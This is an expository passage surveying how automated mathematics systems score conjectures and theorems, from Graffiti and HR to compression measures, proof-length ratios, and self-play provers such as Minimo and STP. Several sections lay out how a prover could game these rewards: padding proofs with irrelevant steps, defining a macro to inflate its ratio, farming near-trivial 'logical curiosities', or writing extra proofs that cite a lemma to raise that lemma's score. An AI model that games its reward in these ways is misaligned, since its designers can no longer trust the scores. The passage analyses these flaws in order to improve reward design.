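By 2000, more than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures. Colton and colleagues credit only two of the programs they surveyed, Graffiti and HR, with adding to mathematics. They attribute part of Graffiti's success to the fact that it produces bounds on graph invariants. Many invariants take a long time to compute, so graph theorists can use almost any good bound on them. Graffiti mostly avoided AM's decline because people had already decided which invariants mattered.

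Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, which dates from 2017, is a descendant of Graffiti that still uses the Dalmatian rule. One of its conjectures is that α is at most μ in any graph where every point has the same number of lines, r, and r is at least 1. Here α is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by a line, and μ is the largest number of lines with no shared endpoints. The proof starts with a set of α points, no two of them joined. Any k of these points have rk lines in total, all leading outside the set, and each neighbour can take at most r of those lines, so the k points have at least k neighbours. By Hall's theorem, every point in the set can therefore be paired with a different neighbour. The lines that join these pairs share no endpoints, so there are at most μ of them. The conjecture still has some value despite its short proof, because it compares two quantities that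 graph theorists already study.

### HR and its measures

Simon Colton named HR after Hardy and Ramanujan. Like AM, it created its own concepts, but by changing tables of examples. In number theory, it could start with a table of the divisors of each number. One of its ten production rules counted the entries for each number, which gave the number of divisors. Another kept the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

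HR could also keep the numbers whose count of divisors is one of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and 6 divides 12, so HR keeps it. It drops 10, which has four divisors, because 4 doesn't divide 10. Colton called these numbers refactorable. They were among 14 interesting sequences HR found that were missing from the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, though mathematicians had already defined them in 1990. One mathematician who has published on refactorable numbers considers them enjoyable recreational mathematics that is unlikely to lead to deep insights.

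When two concepts had identical tables, HR conjectured that they were equivalent. It passed the conjecture to a prover called Otter and, if Otter failed, to a program that searched for counterexamples. Any counterexample went into HR's tables and improved its later conjectures.

One theorem from this work says that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of its divisors. For 16, the sum is 31 and there are 5 divisors. To prove it, note that if a number has two different prime factors, the sum of its divisors is a product of smaller sums, so it can't be prime. The number must therefore be a power of one prime p. If it has ab divisors, with a and b both above 1, then the sum is

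$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{ab-1} = \left(1 + p + \dots + p^{a-1}\right)\left(1 + p^a + \dots + p^{a(b-1)}\right)$$

which isn't prime either.

HR could turn each concept into about 20 others and combine any two concepts into a third, so it needed a way to choose. Its main measures of a concept, including some from later versions, were:

- **Applicability:** the share of the objects in HR's database that the concept applies to.
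- **Parsimony:** higher for a smaller table, because a small table gives shorter descriptions.
- **Novelty:** higher if HR has rarely seen the same categorisation, which is the way a concept sorts objects into groups.
- **Comprehensibility:** higher if HR needed fewer earlier concepts to build this one. The 2000 survey calls this measure complexity.
- **Productivity:** the share of attempts to build on the concept that have produced another new concept.

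HR added these scores together, with weights that the user chose. It rated a conjecture that two concepts were equivalent as more surprising if it had built them in very different ways, and it scored concepts higher if they appeared in surprising conjectures. Researchers still use HR's measures for comparison. For example, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares learned scores with them.

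### Three concepts on the numbers 1 to 30

A small example shows why these measures don't reliably favour good concepts.

| Concept | Which numbers from 1 to 30 | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 | 10/30 |
| Refactorable | 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 | 7/30 |
| Not divisible by 4 | All except 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 23/30 |

If higher applicability is better, "not divisible by 4" ranks first by a wide margin. Ranking by parsimony reverses the order, because the refactorable numbers have the smallest table, but a concept that applied only to the number 17 would be more parsimonious than all three. Colton and colleagues note that programs can treat the same low applicability score in opposite ways. One program might rate the concept of an even prime highly because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only one, while another might discard it because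 it has only one example.

The primes come second under both measures, and combining the two doesn't put them first. For a concept that applies to k numbers, a weighted sum of the measures has the form Ak + B/k. With positive weights, its graph curves upwards, so the largest value is always at one end of the range of k, here 7 or 23. A bonus for concepts that apply to about a third of the numbers would put the primes first, but only someone who already knew the answer would choose a third. The bonus would also stop working on a longer list, since only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime.

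The other measures hardly distinguish the three concepts. By one natural count, HR needs three concepts to build each one. It builds the primes from divisors, the number of divisors and having exactly two divisors, and the dull concept from divisors, being divisible by 4 and not being divisible by 4. The three also sort the numbers in different ways, so all are equally novel when they first appear, as "contains the digit 7" would be.

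Productivity seems more promising, because it depends on what happens to a concept later. Combining "not divisible by 4" with the primes just gives the primes again, which lowers the property's productivity. But combining it with the refactorable numbers gives a new concept (1, 2, 9, 18, ...). Any property that splits most other concepts in two will score well, whether or not the parts are interesting.

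### Rules that people can read

The systems that formed their own concepts mostly had to rate each concept soon after creating it, before anyone could see what it would lead to. Good and dull concepts alike often have a short definition, a moderate number of examples and an unusual categorisation.

This problem gets worse as a program accumulates concepts. A program with 100 concepts can combine them in 4,950 pairs, and one with 300 concepts has 44,850 pairs. A rule that wrongly accepts 1% of pairs would let through about 50 dull concepts in the first case and about 450 in the second. The program then builds more concepts from the ones it accepted. Graffiti mostly avoided this problem because it created very few concepts, and AM and Eurisko relied on Lenat to steer their searches or clear out the results.

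Hand-written rules have the advantage that people can read them and see what went wrong. Lenat could watch what H59 did and find out how it had earned its score. After AM repeatedly composed Compose with itself, he added a rule that treated very regular behaviour as a warning sign, and this stopped most of the repetition. HR's designers stopped it from negating a concept twice in a row, because that would only give back the original concept.

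They could also move a rule to where it was most useful. At first, HR used comprehensibility only to decide which results to show the user. Later versions used it to choose which concepts to build on, and eventually HR stopped creating concepts that took too many steps. Surprise was harder to use this way, because HR could measure it only after making a conjecture.

Repairs can interfere with one another. Lenat had given AM a rule that favoured staying on the same topic, because people disliked seeing it jump between subjects. The rule against regular behaviour was nearly the opposite, so he had to balance the two. Publishing rules in English is also of limited use if the code is different. Lenat couldn't measure what each of AM's heuristics contributed, because he had combined many of them into larger pieces of code.

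Colton and colleagues advise developers to give a program a specific task where possible, and to rate its concepts by how well they help with that task. HR worked this way when a user supplied a correct classification of some algebraic structures called groups and asked for a function that reproduced it. HR found one for all the groups with up to six elements, by counting the triples a, b, c for which a times b is c and b times c is a. Such a task let HR measure how close each concept came to the goal without a general theory of what makes a concept interesting.

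## Scoring by compression and proof length

HR did well when a user gave it a task, because it could then rate each concept by how much it helped with that task. Without a user's task, a program can use compression as the task and rate each concept by how much it shortens the rest of mathematics. Poincaré judged a fact by how much thinking it saves, and a program with a formal library can at least count the symbols a fact saves.

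### Theorems that shorten the rest

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, propose that a system looking for its own theorems should build a library that takes few bits to write down and from which many provable statements follow in at most k steps. A new theorem is worth adding if it brings enough other statements within reach to outweigh its own length.

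For example, a library could store all million sums a + b = c with a and b below 1,000. It could instead store the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and derive any of the million in a few steps. Adding 387 + 256 = 643 to this shorter library would save a few steps on one sum but make the library longer, so the library would score worse under the objective.

Some easy tricks also fail to improve the objective. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" produces one theorem about as long as the hundred were, so bundling gains nothing. Adding an ugly variant of a known theorem also gains nothing if the variant is no shorter and no more helpful in later proofs. A reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many proofs does improve the objective, although Gangloff points out that it has no novelty. Euclid's theorem should do better than the reversal fact, because many proofs need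 a prime larger than some given number and hardly any use a property of 8712.

The difficulty is deciding which statements to count. Bengio and Whitammer want to compress the set of all provable statements, nearly all of which are trivia. A proof of any statement t also proves "t or X" for every X, so every theorem yields infinitely many others in one step. The count only makes sense if each statement is weighted by how much it matters. Weights taken from Mathlib would reflect what people had already selected, and the compression objective would then refine their judgement. Equal weights for all statements of the same length would reward a system for compressing trivia.

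Bengio and Whitammer suggest a related test. A learner is trained on the library and then predicts whether statements it hasn't seen are provable. More accurate predictions indicate a better library. They say the test is easier to run with a given distribution over statements, and they propose using a held-out part of Mathlib. They concede that the main objective takes too much computation to evaluate directly, so they suggest approximating it by how, and how often, later proofs use a theorem.

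### Names for numbers and names for strings

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Is All You Need* that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from everything else that has a proof. They model a piece of mathematics as a string of basic symbols, and a definition or lemma as a macro, one new symbol that stands for a longer string.

Their leading example is place notation. With a single symbol for 1, writing 999 takes 999 symbols. If 10, 100 and the higher powers of ten each get a macro, then 999 takes nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, or 27 symbols. Every number up to 1,998 takes at most 27 symbols, and every number up to 19,998 takes at most 36. Each additional nine symbols extend the range about tenfold, yet numbers up to a million need only six macros.

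A denser set of macros can compress numbers even further. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so if every square had its own macro, four symbols would be enough for any number. But covering the numbers up to a million would take about a thousand macros, which people would have to remember. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics works near the sparse end, where a few macros provide a lot of compression.

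Numbers compress this well because the order of the units doesn't matter, whereas in strings it does. Ten letters, each a or b, form only 11 different collections if order is ignored, but 1,024 different strings, which is too many for a short list of macros to cover. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of macros of each length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, the gain is at most a constant factor. For strings of two letters, with one macro for each length from 2 upwards, their bound on that factor is below nine.

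| Symbols allowed | Numbers, with macros for powers of ten | Strings of a and b, with one macro per length |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Every number up to 1,998 | Some string of 243 letters is out of reach |
| 270 | Every number up to about 2 × 10³⁰ | Some string of 2,430 letters is out of reach |

The strings do worse even though they have far more macros. Compressing them by more than a constant factor requires a set of macros that grows exponentially with string length. Compression depends on how fast the number of possibilities grows, and Aksenov and colleagues point out that some systems in which order matters still grow slowly enough to compress like numbers.

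Formal mathematics as a whole grows explosively. The "silliest example" given by Barkeshli and colleagues starts with ten propositions, joins every pair with "and", and repeats the step on the results. Four rounds produce roughly 100, 10,000, 100 million, and 10¹⁶ propositions. Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics is a thin, slowly growing region within formal mathematics.

### How far Mathlib unfolds

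They test the inference on a version of Mathlib from October 2025, with about 464,000 elements, including definitions, lemmas and theorems. They measure three things about an element:

- **Wrapped length:** the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its Lean source.
- **Unwrapped length:** the number of basic items left after replacing every name with what it stands for, over and over, until only Lean's core notions remain.
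- **Depth:** the longest chain of names that one has to unfold on the way down.

Suppose that A mentions four basic items, B mentions A three times and one basic item, and C mentions B twice and A once. Their depths are 1, 2 and 3. A's unwrapped length is 4, B's is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and C's is 2 × 13 + 4 = 30, although none of them contains more than four mentions.

In Mathlib this growth continues for about 300 levels, with the median unwrapped length roughly doubling at each level. The longest element, a result in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic items. Each extra token in the source is associated with an unwrapped length about 1.3 times as long. The median wrapped length, however, stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth.

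This pattern fits the model of numbers much better than the models of strings. With a modest supply of macros for strings, hardly any macro would contain another, so the depth would stop at about 1. With an exponential supply, wrapped length would rise with the square of the depth. But the match with numbers is looser than this suggests, because Aksenov and colleagues couldn't identify which elements of Mathlib correspond to the macros, and they got little compression when they used only the definitions.

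A worthless library could also have the same profile, so the data fall short of what a specification needs. Let P₁ be the statement "0 = 0 and 0 = 0", let P₂ be "P₁ and P₁", and continue in this way for 300 levels. Lean would accept the whole library, in which each definition has the same length, each proof uses the previous one twice, and the unwrapped length roughly doubles at every level.

Aksenov and colleagues compare Mathlib with mathematical models, but not with trivia organised in equally neat layers. They argue that large parts of formal mathematics resist compression. Their example is the theorem that some long, arbitrary logical formula is false for every choice of its variables. They expect no system of definitions to give short proofs of such theorems in general. So there is reasonable evidence that valued mathematics compresses well, but a prover that optimises for compression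 would rely on the converse, that mathematics which compresses well is valuable, and this fails for the P's.

### Three scores for an explorer

Aksenov and colleagues turn their account into scores that could guide an AI system. Write W for wrapped length and U for unwrapped length, and let an element have a statement S and a proof B. Reductive compression measures how much the existing names shorten the whole element:

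$$T = \frac{U(S) + U(B)}{W(S) + W(B)}$$

Deductive compression is the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, both with names in place:

$$I = \frac{W(B)}{W(S)}$$

The case for reductive compression rests on the Mathlib data, but some of those data count against it. One entry proves that 0 is infinitesimal in the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely small quantities. It has 8 tokens and unfolds to 3.6 × 10³¹ basic items, so its score is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. The theorem is almost trivial, and its high score comes from the construction of the hyperreals. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that a system track the average score as it moves from region to region, but they warn that this could bias the system towards abstraction for its own sake. The average would also keep rising in the library of P's.

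Deductive compression, the ratio of a theorem's proof length to its statement length, has a more natural appeal. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state but has an enormous proof. There is also some evidence for the measure. Gangloff found that this ratio alone ranks a theorem that people singled out above one they didn't in 67% to 69% of pairs.

But some theorems in logic have extreme ratios of proof length to statement length and are of little interest. One example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of this statement within the system must have length at least on the order of √k. If k has a short description, such as 10¹⁰⁰, the statement stays short, but its proof needs something like 10⁵⁰ symbols. Nobody could write that proof down, but a prover could choose a smaller k whose proof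 just fits in its memory, earn the reward, and repeat with k + 1. Aksenov and colleagues call such theorems logical curiosities.

Their remedy borrows from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. At each step, an imaginary walker in the library either moves to something the current element cites or jumps to another element, favoring those with a high weighted sum of T and I. An element's final score is the share of time the walker spends there.

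Suppose theorems A and B each have a weighted sum of 4 and cite only a lemma L, which has a weighted sum of 2 and cites nothing. From A or B, the walker follows the citation to L half the time and otherwise jumps. From L, it always jumps. In the long run it spends 43% of its time at L and 29% at each theorem. The lemma ranks highest, despite its lower sum, because both theorems cite it.

This corrects for lemmas that look modest but support many other results. It doesn't deal with the theorems about k, because an element with an astronomical ratio attracts nearly all the jumps. Aksenov and colleagues say the balance between citations and jumps would need tuning to keep the walker from getting stuck at such elements or at the axioms. An open-ended prover also writes the library on which it is scored, so it could raise a lemma's score by adding long proofs that cite it. Aksenov and colleagues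 have not tested the walk on Mathlib, and they say such scores have yet to be compared systematically with human judgement.

### Paying for long proofs

The ratio of proof length to statement length is already used as a criterion. Gangloff gives *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (Patel, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) as the example of a system that relies on it. The ratio is attractive because a program can compute it without human input once the checker accepts a proof. A theorem with a high ratio also saves work, because later proofs can cite a short statement instead of repeating a long argument.

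*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) rewards longer statements, which the ratio would penalise. In its system, one agent proposes statements and the other tries to stop it from finding one that is provable enough. The proposing agent gets its main reward for finding such a statement, plus a small reward for length, which serves as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity.

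Euclid's theorem is a problem for the ratio because its proof takes only a few lines. The obvious proof of the reversal fact checks all 9,000 four-digit numbers, so that fact would easily score higher. Mathlib has a real example of a routine computation with a huge proof. The Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 grid of whole numbers that describes an exceptional kind of symmetry, has determinant 1. Aryal (2026) found in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that the proof takes 561,653 steps when written out in full. Naming its repeated pieces would reduce that to 21,052.

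That figure counts the steps that Lean's kernel checks. Much of the proof comes from a tactic, a command that generates proof steps automatically. In the source file, a call to a tactic is a single token however many steps it generates, which is why Aksenov and colleagues count tokens. Counting tokens would remove much of the advantage of routine computations, but it also makes a theorem's score depend on which tactics somebody has programmed, so a new tactic lowers the scores of a class of theorems.

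The prover's own ability has the same effect. Gangloff notes that what is hard for a given prover reveals as much about the prover as about the result. For the 16 multiples of 37 on the calculator pad, the ratio scores 16 separate divisions higher than the line of algebra that explains them all. Training on this ratio would reward a prover for avoiding the explanation, which is the part that Lange, and probably most mathematicians, would want.

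A prover could also raise its score by padding its proofs. If a statement has 10 tokens and its proof has 20, the ratio of proof length to statement length is 2. Adding 980 tokens of true but irrelevant claims to the proof raises the ratio to 100, and the checker still accepts the proof because unnecessary valid steps don't make it invalid. Unused claims are easy to delete, but a prover can also add needless detours that later steps depend on. Using the length of the shortest proof would be fairer, but finding that proof usually takes far too much computation. Designers could instead run each proof through a program that shortens it. Aryal cites ProofOptimizer, which more than halves the length of provers' output on competition problems. The reward would then depend on how well the program shortened proofs.

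An open-ended prover could inflate the ratio even more simply by writing a definition. It could define Q as the claim that all one million of the earlier sums are correct. The theorem "Q" then has a statement one token long and a proof that covers a million cases. Aksenov and colleagues mention an alternative that would prevent this by unfolding every name in both the statement and the proof before dividing. Q then unfolds to a million sums, and its ratio falls back to that of ordinary arithmetic. The unfolded ratio would also strongly favour theorems like Fermat's, which take few concepts to state but a great many to prove. But it brings back the problem of the E₈ determinant, since unfolding also exposes every step that a tactic produced.

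### How provers use lemmas

If good mathematics expresses a lot in a small space, then a good proof should state a repeated argument once, as a lemma, and reuse it. George Boolos gave an example of an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but could not fit in the physical universe without them. Aryal's study measures how much real proofs benefit from this reuse.

Aryal took a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's October 2026 release and compared them with Mathlib, some smaller AI-written collections and two human research projects. The method starts by removing every intermediate claim inside a proof and putting the claim's own proof wherever the argument used it. A program then looks for identical pieces and works out which ones would repay the cost of a name. If a claim has a proof of size p and the argument uses it u times, naming it saves space when

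$$(u-1)\,p > u+1$$

If a proof uses a 10-step claim three times, the claim takes 30 steps without a name and 14 with one. If the proof uses it only once, naming it adds 2 steps.

The table shows how much of the available saving the authors' own claims could achieve, after removing the claims that waste space. Its last column gives the share of proofs that are longer with their claims than without them.

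| Collection | Available compression used | Same, in proofs without automation | Proofs longer with their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Math, Inc., sphere packing | 14% | 33% | 50% |

Automation accounts for a good part of the gap. Tactics generate long, repetitive passages in a proof, and authors can't remove the repetition by naming the repeated pieces. OpenAI's proofs use automation more than Mathlib's do, so they contain more of this repetition. The comparison is fairer with automation excluded, and OpenAI's proofs still do clearly worse.

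These are percentages of small amounts. Naming every worthwhile repeated piece would shorten Mathlib's proofs by about 3% on average and OpenAI's by about 8%. The useful claims already in the proofs save about 2% in both collections, so OpenAI's share is lower mainly because its proofs contain more repetition. These savings are far below 10¹⁰⁴ because Aryal looks for repetition inside single proofs and leaves Mathlib's names in place, whereas Aksenov and colleagues unfold the whole library. Aryal also treated each project's own lemmas as claims and found no significant difference between OpenAI and Mathlib at that level.

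The comparison between people and machines also reflects differences in editing and purpose. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs and enforce a common style before accepting them, while OpenAI's projects aim at particular results. The human research projects are closer to OpenAI's in purpose, but they come from only two efforts. Aryal's program also detects only exact repeats, so it misses the saving from a lemma that contains a variable and applies to different cases each time, as mathematicians' lemmas usually do.

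In Mathlib, 74% of the intermediate claims inside proofs are used only once, so by the formula above each of them makes its proof slightly longer. Mathlib's contributors value concise proofs but include these claims anyway, presumably because they make an argument easier to follow. A prover rewarded for short proofs would drop most of these claims, and one rewarded for long proofs would add many more.

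In the study, two in five of OpenAI's proofs are longer than they would be without their intermediate claims. If a designer used the ratio as a reward for proofs like these, part of the score would measure how the prover writes. Aryal notes that the measurements describe the proofs and do not assess the worth of the theorems.

### Counting in a different language

All of these scores count symbols in some language, so they depend on which language is used. With macros for the powers of ten, 1,000,000 takes one symbol and 1,048,576 takes 31. With macros for the powers of two, 1,000,000 takes 7 symbols and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes one, so neither number is simpler in itself. A system that scored numbers by their length in base ten could favour facts that depend on how people write numbers, as the reversal fact does.

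The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, but no program can compute it for every string. Kolmogorov complexity also reflects structure that definitions miss. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π, but nobody knows how to shorten those digits by naming repeated patterns. Aksenov and colleagues prefer definitions because a system can apply and check them quickly, and they ask whether some useful method lies between definitions and arbitrary programs.

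No comparable guarantee limits how much proof length depends on the choice of language. Aksenov and colleagues point out that even when two formal systems prove the same theorems, translating a proof from one to the other can lengthen it by more than any computable function of its original length. A theorem could therefore look deep in one system and routine in the other. Such extreme cases may be rare in practice, but a designer can't rule them out by choosing a popular language.

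Barkeshli and colleagues are looking for universal measures of importance based on logical structure alone. They picture all provable statements as points in a network, where each step of reasoning links some statements to a conclusion, and they consider features such as hubs and bottlenecks. They acknowledge that the network's shape depends heavily on the details of the symbolic language, so the earlier problem with languages applies here too.

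They also allow that human mathematics could have turned out differently. They compare it to the history of life, in which natural laws set limits and chance events determined much of what happened within them. If that is right, even a perfect structural measure would miss some of what mathematicians value, because some of it comes from history.

Under their criteria, a system that discovers mathematics by itself should select a small number of its results and give reasons for choosing them. One acceptable reason is how much a theorem compresses the network of proofs. A separate criterion requires independent checks on the selection, including evaluation by people.

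## Rewarding a prover for conjectures at the edge of its ability

Scores based on compression or proof length rate a finished theorem. A designer can instead rate a conjecture by how much the prover would learn from attempting it. AI researchers call this intrinsic motivation, which means rewarding a system for its own learning rather than for reaching an outside goal. The rules of Go give a program an outside goal because they determine who wins. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that mathematics has no such rule.

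The reward goes to statements that the prover currently finds hard but can still prove, because it learns nothing from easy ones and gets no proof to learn from when a statement is far beyond its ability.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber gave this idea a general form in the 2000s. A learner has a model, which consists of the rules it has picked up so far, and uses it to store its data in fewer bits. Its reward is the amount by which learning shortens the total:

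$$\text{progress} = \big[L(M_{\text{old}}) + L(D \mid M_{\text{old}})\big] - \big[L(M_{\text{new}}) + L(D \mid M_{\text{new}})\big]$$

D is all the data so far, including the latest observation. L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data using the model. Compression progress is the total length before learning minus the total length afterwards.

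Suppose a table lists 1,000 totals, starting with 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5. A learner that knows no rule and stores each total in 20 bits needs 20,000 bits. If it discovers that the nth total is n², it can replace the table with a rule of perhaps 200 bits, so its progress is 19,800 bits. It makes no progress from seeing the same table again, or from a table of random numbers, which no rule can shorten. A learner rewarded for surprise would keep returning to the random table. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows only static.

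This reward depends on what the learner already knows, unlike a score for how well a theorem compresses a library. A learner could earn a large reward from Euclid's theorem once and nothing afterwards.

A learner can measure its progress only after learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a system choosing its next task therefore needs to forecast its progress. They combine the learner's compressed past experience with a new object and consider the shortest program that can print both within r steps of computation. As r grows, this program sometimes gets shorter, and each drop in length is a discovery. They call the object interesting if more drops are likely. In the most interesting case, the object and the past experience help to compress each other, much as Fuchsian functions and non-Euclidean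 geometry turned out to share their transformations.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. Expected progress is much higher if short programs tend to generate the data than if all strings of a given length are equally likely. Experiments on three very simple computing systems agreed with the theory, but none involved a theorem prover.

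This suggests a stopping rule where a prover leaves an area after a long time without progress. In mathematics, a prover following this rule would sometimes give up too early. For example, it would probably have stopped trying to improve the upper bound on Ramsey numbers long before the breakthrough of 2023.

Since no program can compute these shortest lengths in general, working systems use a cheaper signal, which is how often the prover succeeds.

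### One proof in sixteen attempts

A conjecture's solve rate is the share of a prover's attempts that produce a correct proof. One common rule keeps a conjecture if its solve rate is above 0 and at most ¼. Another gives it a reward of 1 minus the solve rate, or nothing if the prover never proves it. Without this exception, a conjecturer could earn the maximum reward by proposing false statements.

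| Proofs found | First rule | Second rule | What the conjecture might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | Discard | 0 | A triviality, or a great theorem that the prover knows well |
| 1 of 16 | Keep | 0.94 | A real challenge, or a simple fact in awkward wording |
| 0 of 16 | Discard | 0 | False, impossible to settle, or too hard for now |

A suitable conjecture can also earn nothing by chance, because a prover that succeeds in 5% of attempts on average will fail all 16 about 44% of the time.

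Neither rule uses the content of the statement. A good prover today would prove Euclid's theorem every time, so the theorem would earn no reward. Until a prover could prove it, the Riemann hypothesis would earn no reward either, the same as 0 = 1.

### Minimo, starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, which starts with a randomly initialised language model and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It has no human proofs to imitate. Each round has four steps:

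1. The model proposes 200 conjectures. A separate program restricts each symbol to those that could legally come next, so even an untrained model writes well-formed statements.
2. The model searches for a proof of each conjecture, within a fixed budget.
3. Minimo rates the difficulty of each proved conjecture by how unlikely the current model was to choose the steps of its proof. It labels the hardest 10% "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy".
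4. The model trains on the proofs and the labelled conjectures, then aims for hard conjectures in the next round.

At first the model can prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, so Minimo also uses failed searches. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for example, the model may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the conjecture. When Poesia and colleagues removed this step, the model ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

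The gain was measured on 35 logic theorems from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the *Natural Number Game*, a tutorial for Lean. Minimo had trained on neither, but it proved more of both over the five rounds. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which requires induction on the right variable. These are small tests, but they show that a prover can get better at problems written by people by practising on its own.

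The conjectures themselves did not become more interesting. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last round was:

$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e\,(e\,(e\,(g^{-1})^2))$$

Here e is the identity element, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and the assumption makes the last factor e as well. The conjecture therefore reduces to e = e, one of the trivial statements Minimo had generated at the start, although proving it in this form took nine steps.

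Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of lemmas and definitions. Minimo proves everything directly from the axioms and can't name anything it finds, so it mostly makes conjectures harder by making them longer.

### STP and barely provable statements

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied the idea to Lean with a language model that had already trained on many proofs. The name stands for Self-play Theorem Prover, because one model acts as both conjecturer and prover:

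1. The conjecturer reads a theorem that the prover has already proved, its proof, and usually a lemma from that proof. It then writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. It also makes 32 attempts at each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated automatically into Lean.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the prover trains on the correct proofs.
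4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures with a solve rate above 0 and at most ¼, after further filtering.

To be relevant, a conjecture must have a proof that uses the lemma the conjecturer was given. For elegance, STP divides the length of the shortest proof it found by the length of the statement and drops the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratios. This is the deductive compression ratio of Aksenov and colleagues, which STP uses as a filter instead of a goal. STP then reweights the remaining conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved problems. Dong and Ma added this step because early versions drifted into algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorem was about something else.

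STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best, 13.2%, came from a different model trained by expert iteration, in which a prover learns only from its correct proofs of given problems. STP also improved faster than expert iteration when both started from the same model. On miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, STP solved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for a leading prover built on the same base model.

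The conjectures helped because they gave the prover far more correct proofs to learn from. At one point in a parallel experiment with another proof assistant, Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved problems succeeded. The prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures.

Dong and Ma also picked out three examples to show the conjectures' quality. One is that the remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1. The conjecturer started from the theorem that this remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is a weaker version of something the prover had already proved. Dong and Ma acknowledge that it is "unlikely to be included in any datasets", but suggest that it may help the model connect its techniques in algebra and number theory.

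Another sample output, which they give only to illustrate the format, assumes that a, b and c are positive with a + b + c = 1. Part of its conclusion is

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2} + \frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2} + \frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2} \ \ge\ \frac{3}{4}$$

Every denominator is 1, so this says that 3 is at least ¾.

The elegance filter can remove a long statement with a quick proof, but a clumsy statement passes if its shortest known proof is long enough. STP generated 3.6 million conjectures in its Lean run. Reading them at one a minute would take about 30 years of full-time work, and the training reward would not help a reader choose which to read first.

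### LeanConjecturer and repeated success

Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, kept the conjecturer fixed and put the work into filtering. OpenAI's o3 model read 40 files from Mathlib and wrote variations on their theorems, using its earlier output as material for later rounds. Three checks then reduced the number of conjectures:

| Check | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| All conjectures generated | 12,289 |
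| Lean can read the statement | 10,950 |
| Lean's search finds no existing theorem that proves it | 4,130 |
| A standard tactic called aesop can't prove it | 3,776 |

The last check counts a statement as non-trivial if one tactic, aesop, fails to prove it. False statements therefore pass easily, and so do true ones that are only slightly too hard for aesop.

Onda and colleagues then trained a prover on 192 conjectures about topology, with a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a failure. They made 128 attempts at each conjecture, or 24,576 in all. Correct proofs rose from 2,285 to 5,307, but the number of conjectures with at least one proof rose only from 47 to 50. On 14 conjectures about a related concept, the prover solved nine both before and after training. Training made the prover much more reliable on problems it could already solve but hardly extended its range, so the count of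 correct proofs alone would overstate the gain in its mathematical ability.

One verified theorem is that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. A set is pre-open if it is contained in the interior of its closure, and semi-open if it is contained in the closure of its interior. The proof takes one line, because taking the closure of both sides of the first inclusion gives the second inclusion for the closure of the set. But the theorem connects two concepts that topologists use. Other verified results are minor facts that a library needs, such as the fact that the empty set is pre-open.

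A related system, described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), rediscovered a research-level theorem. But its developers call the propositions they highlighted "relatively natural to conjecture" and aim for deeper statements in future work.

### Padding and copying

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that conjecturers get worse in longer runs. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related one, and the prover makes eight attempts at it. Conjectures that the prover never proves earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30%. For the rest,

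$$\text{reward} = (1 - \text{solve rate}) \times \text{Guide score}$$

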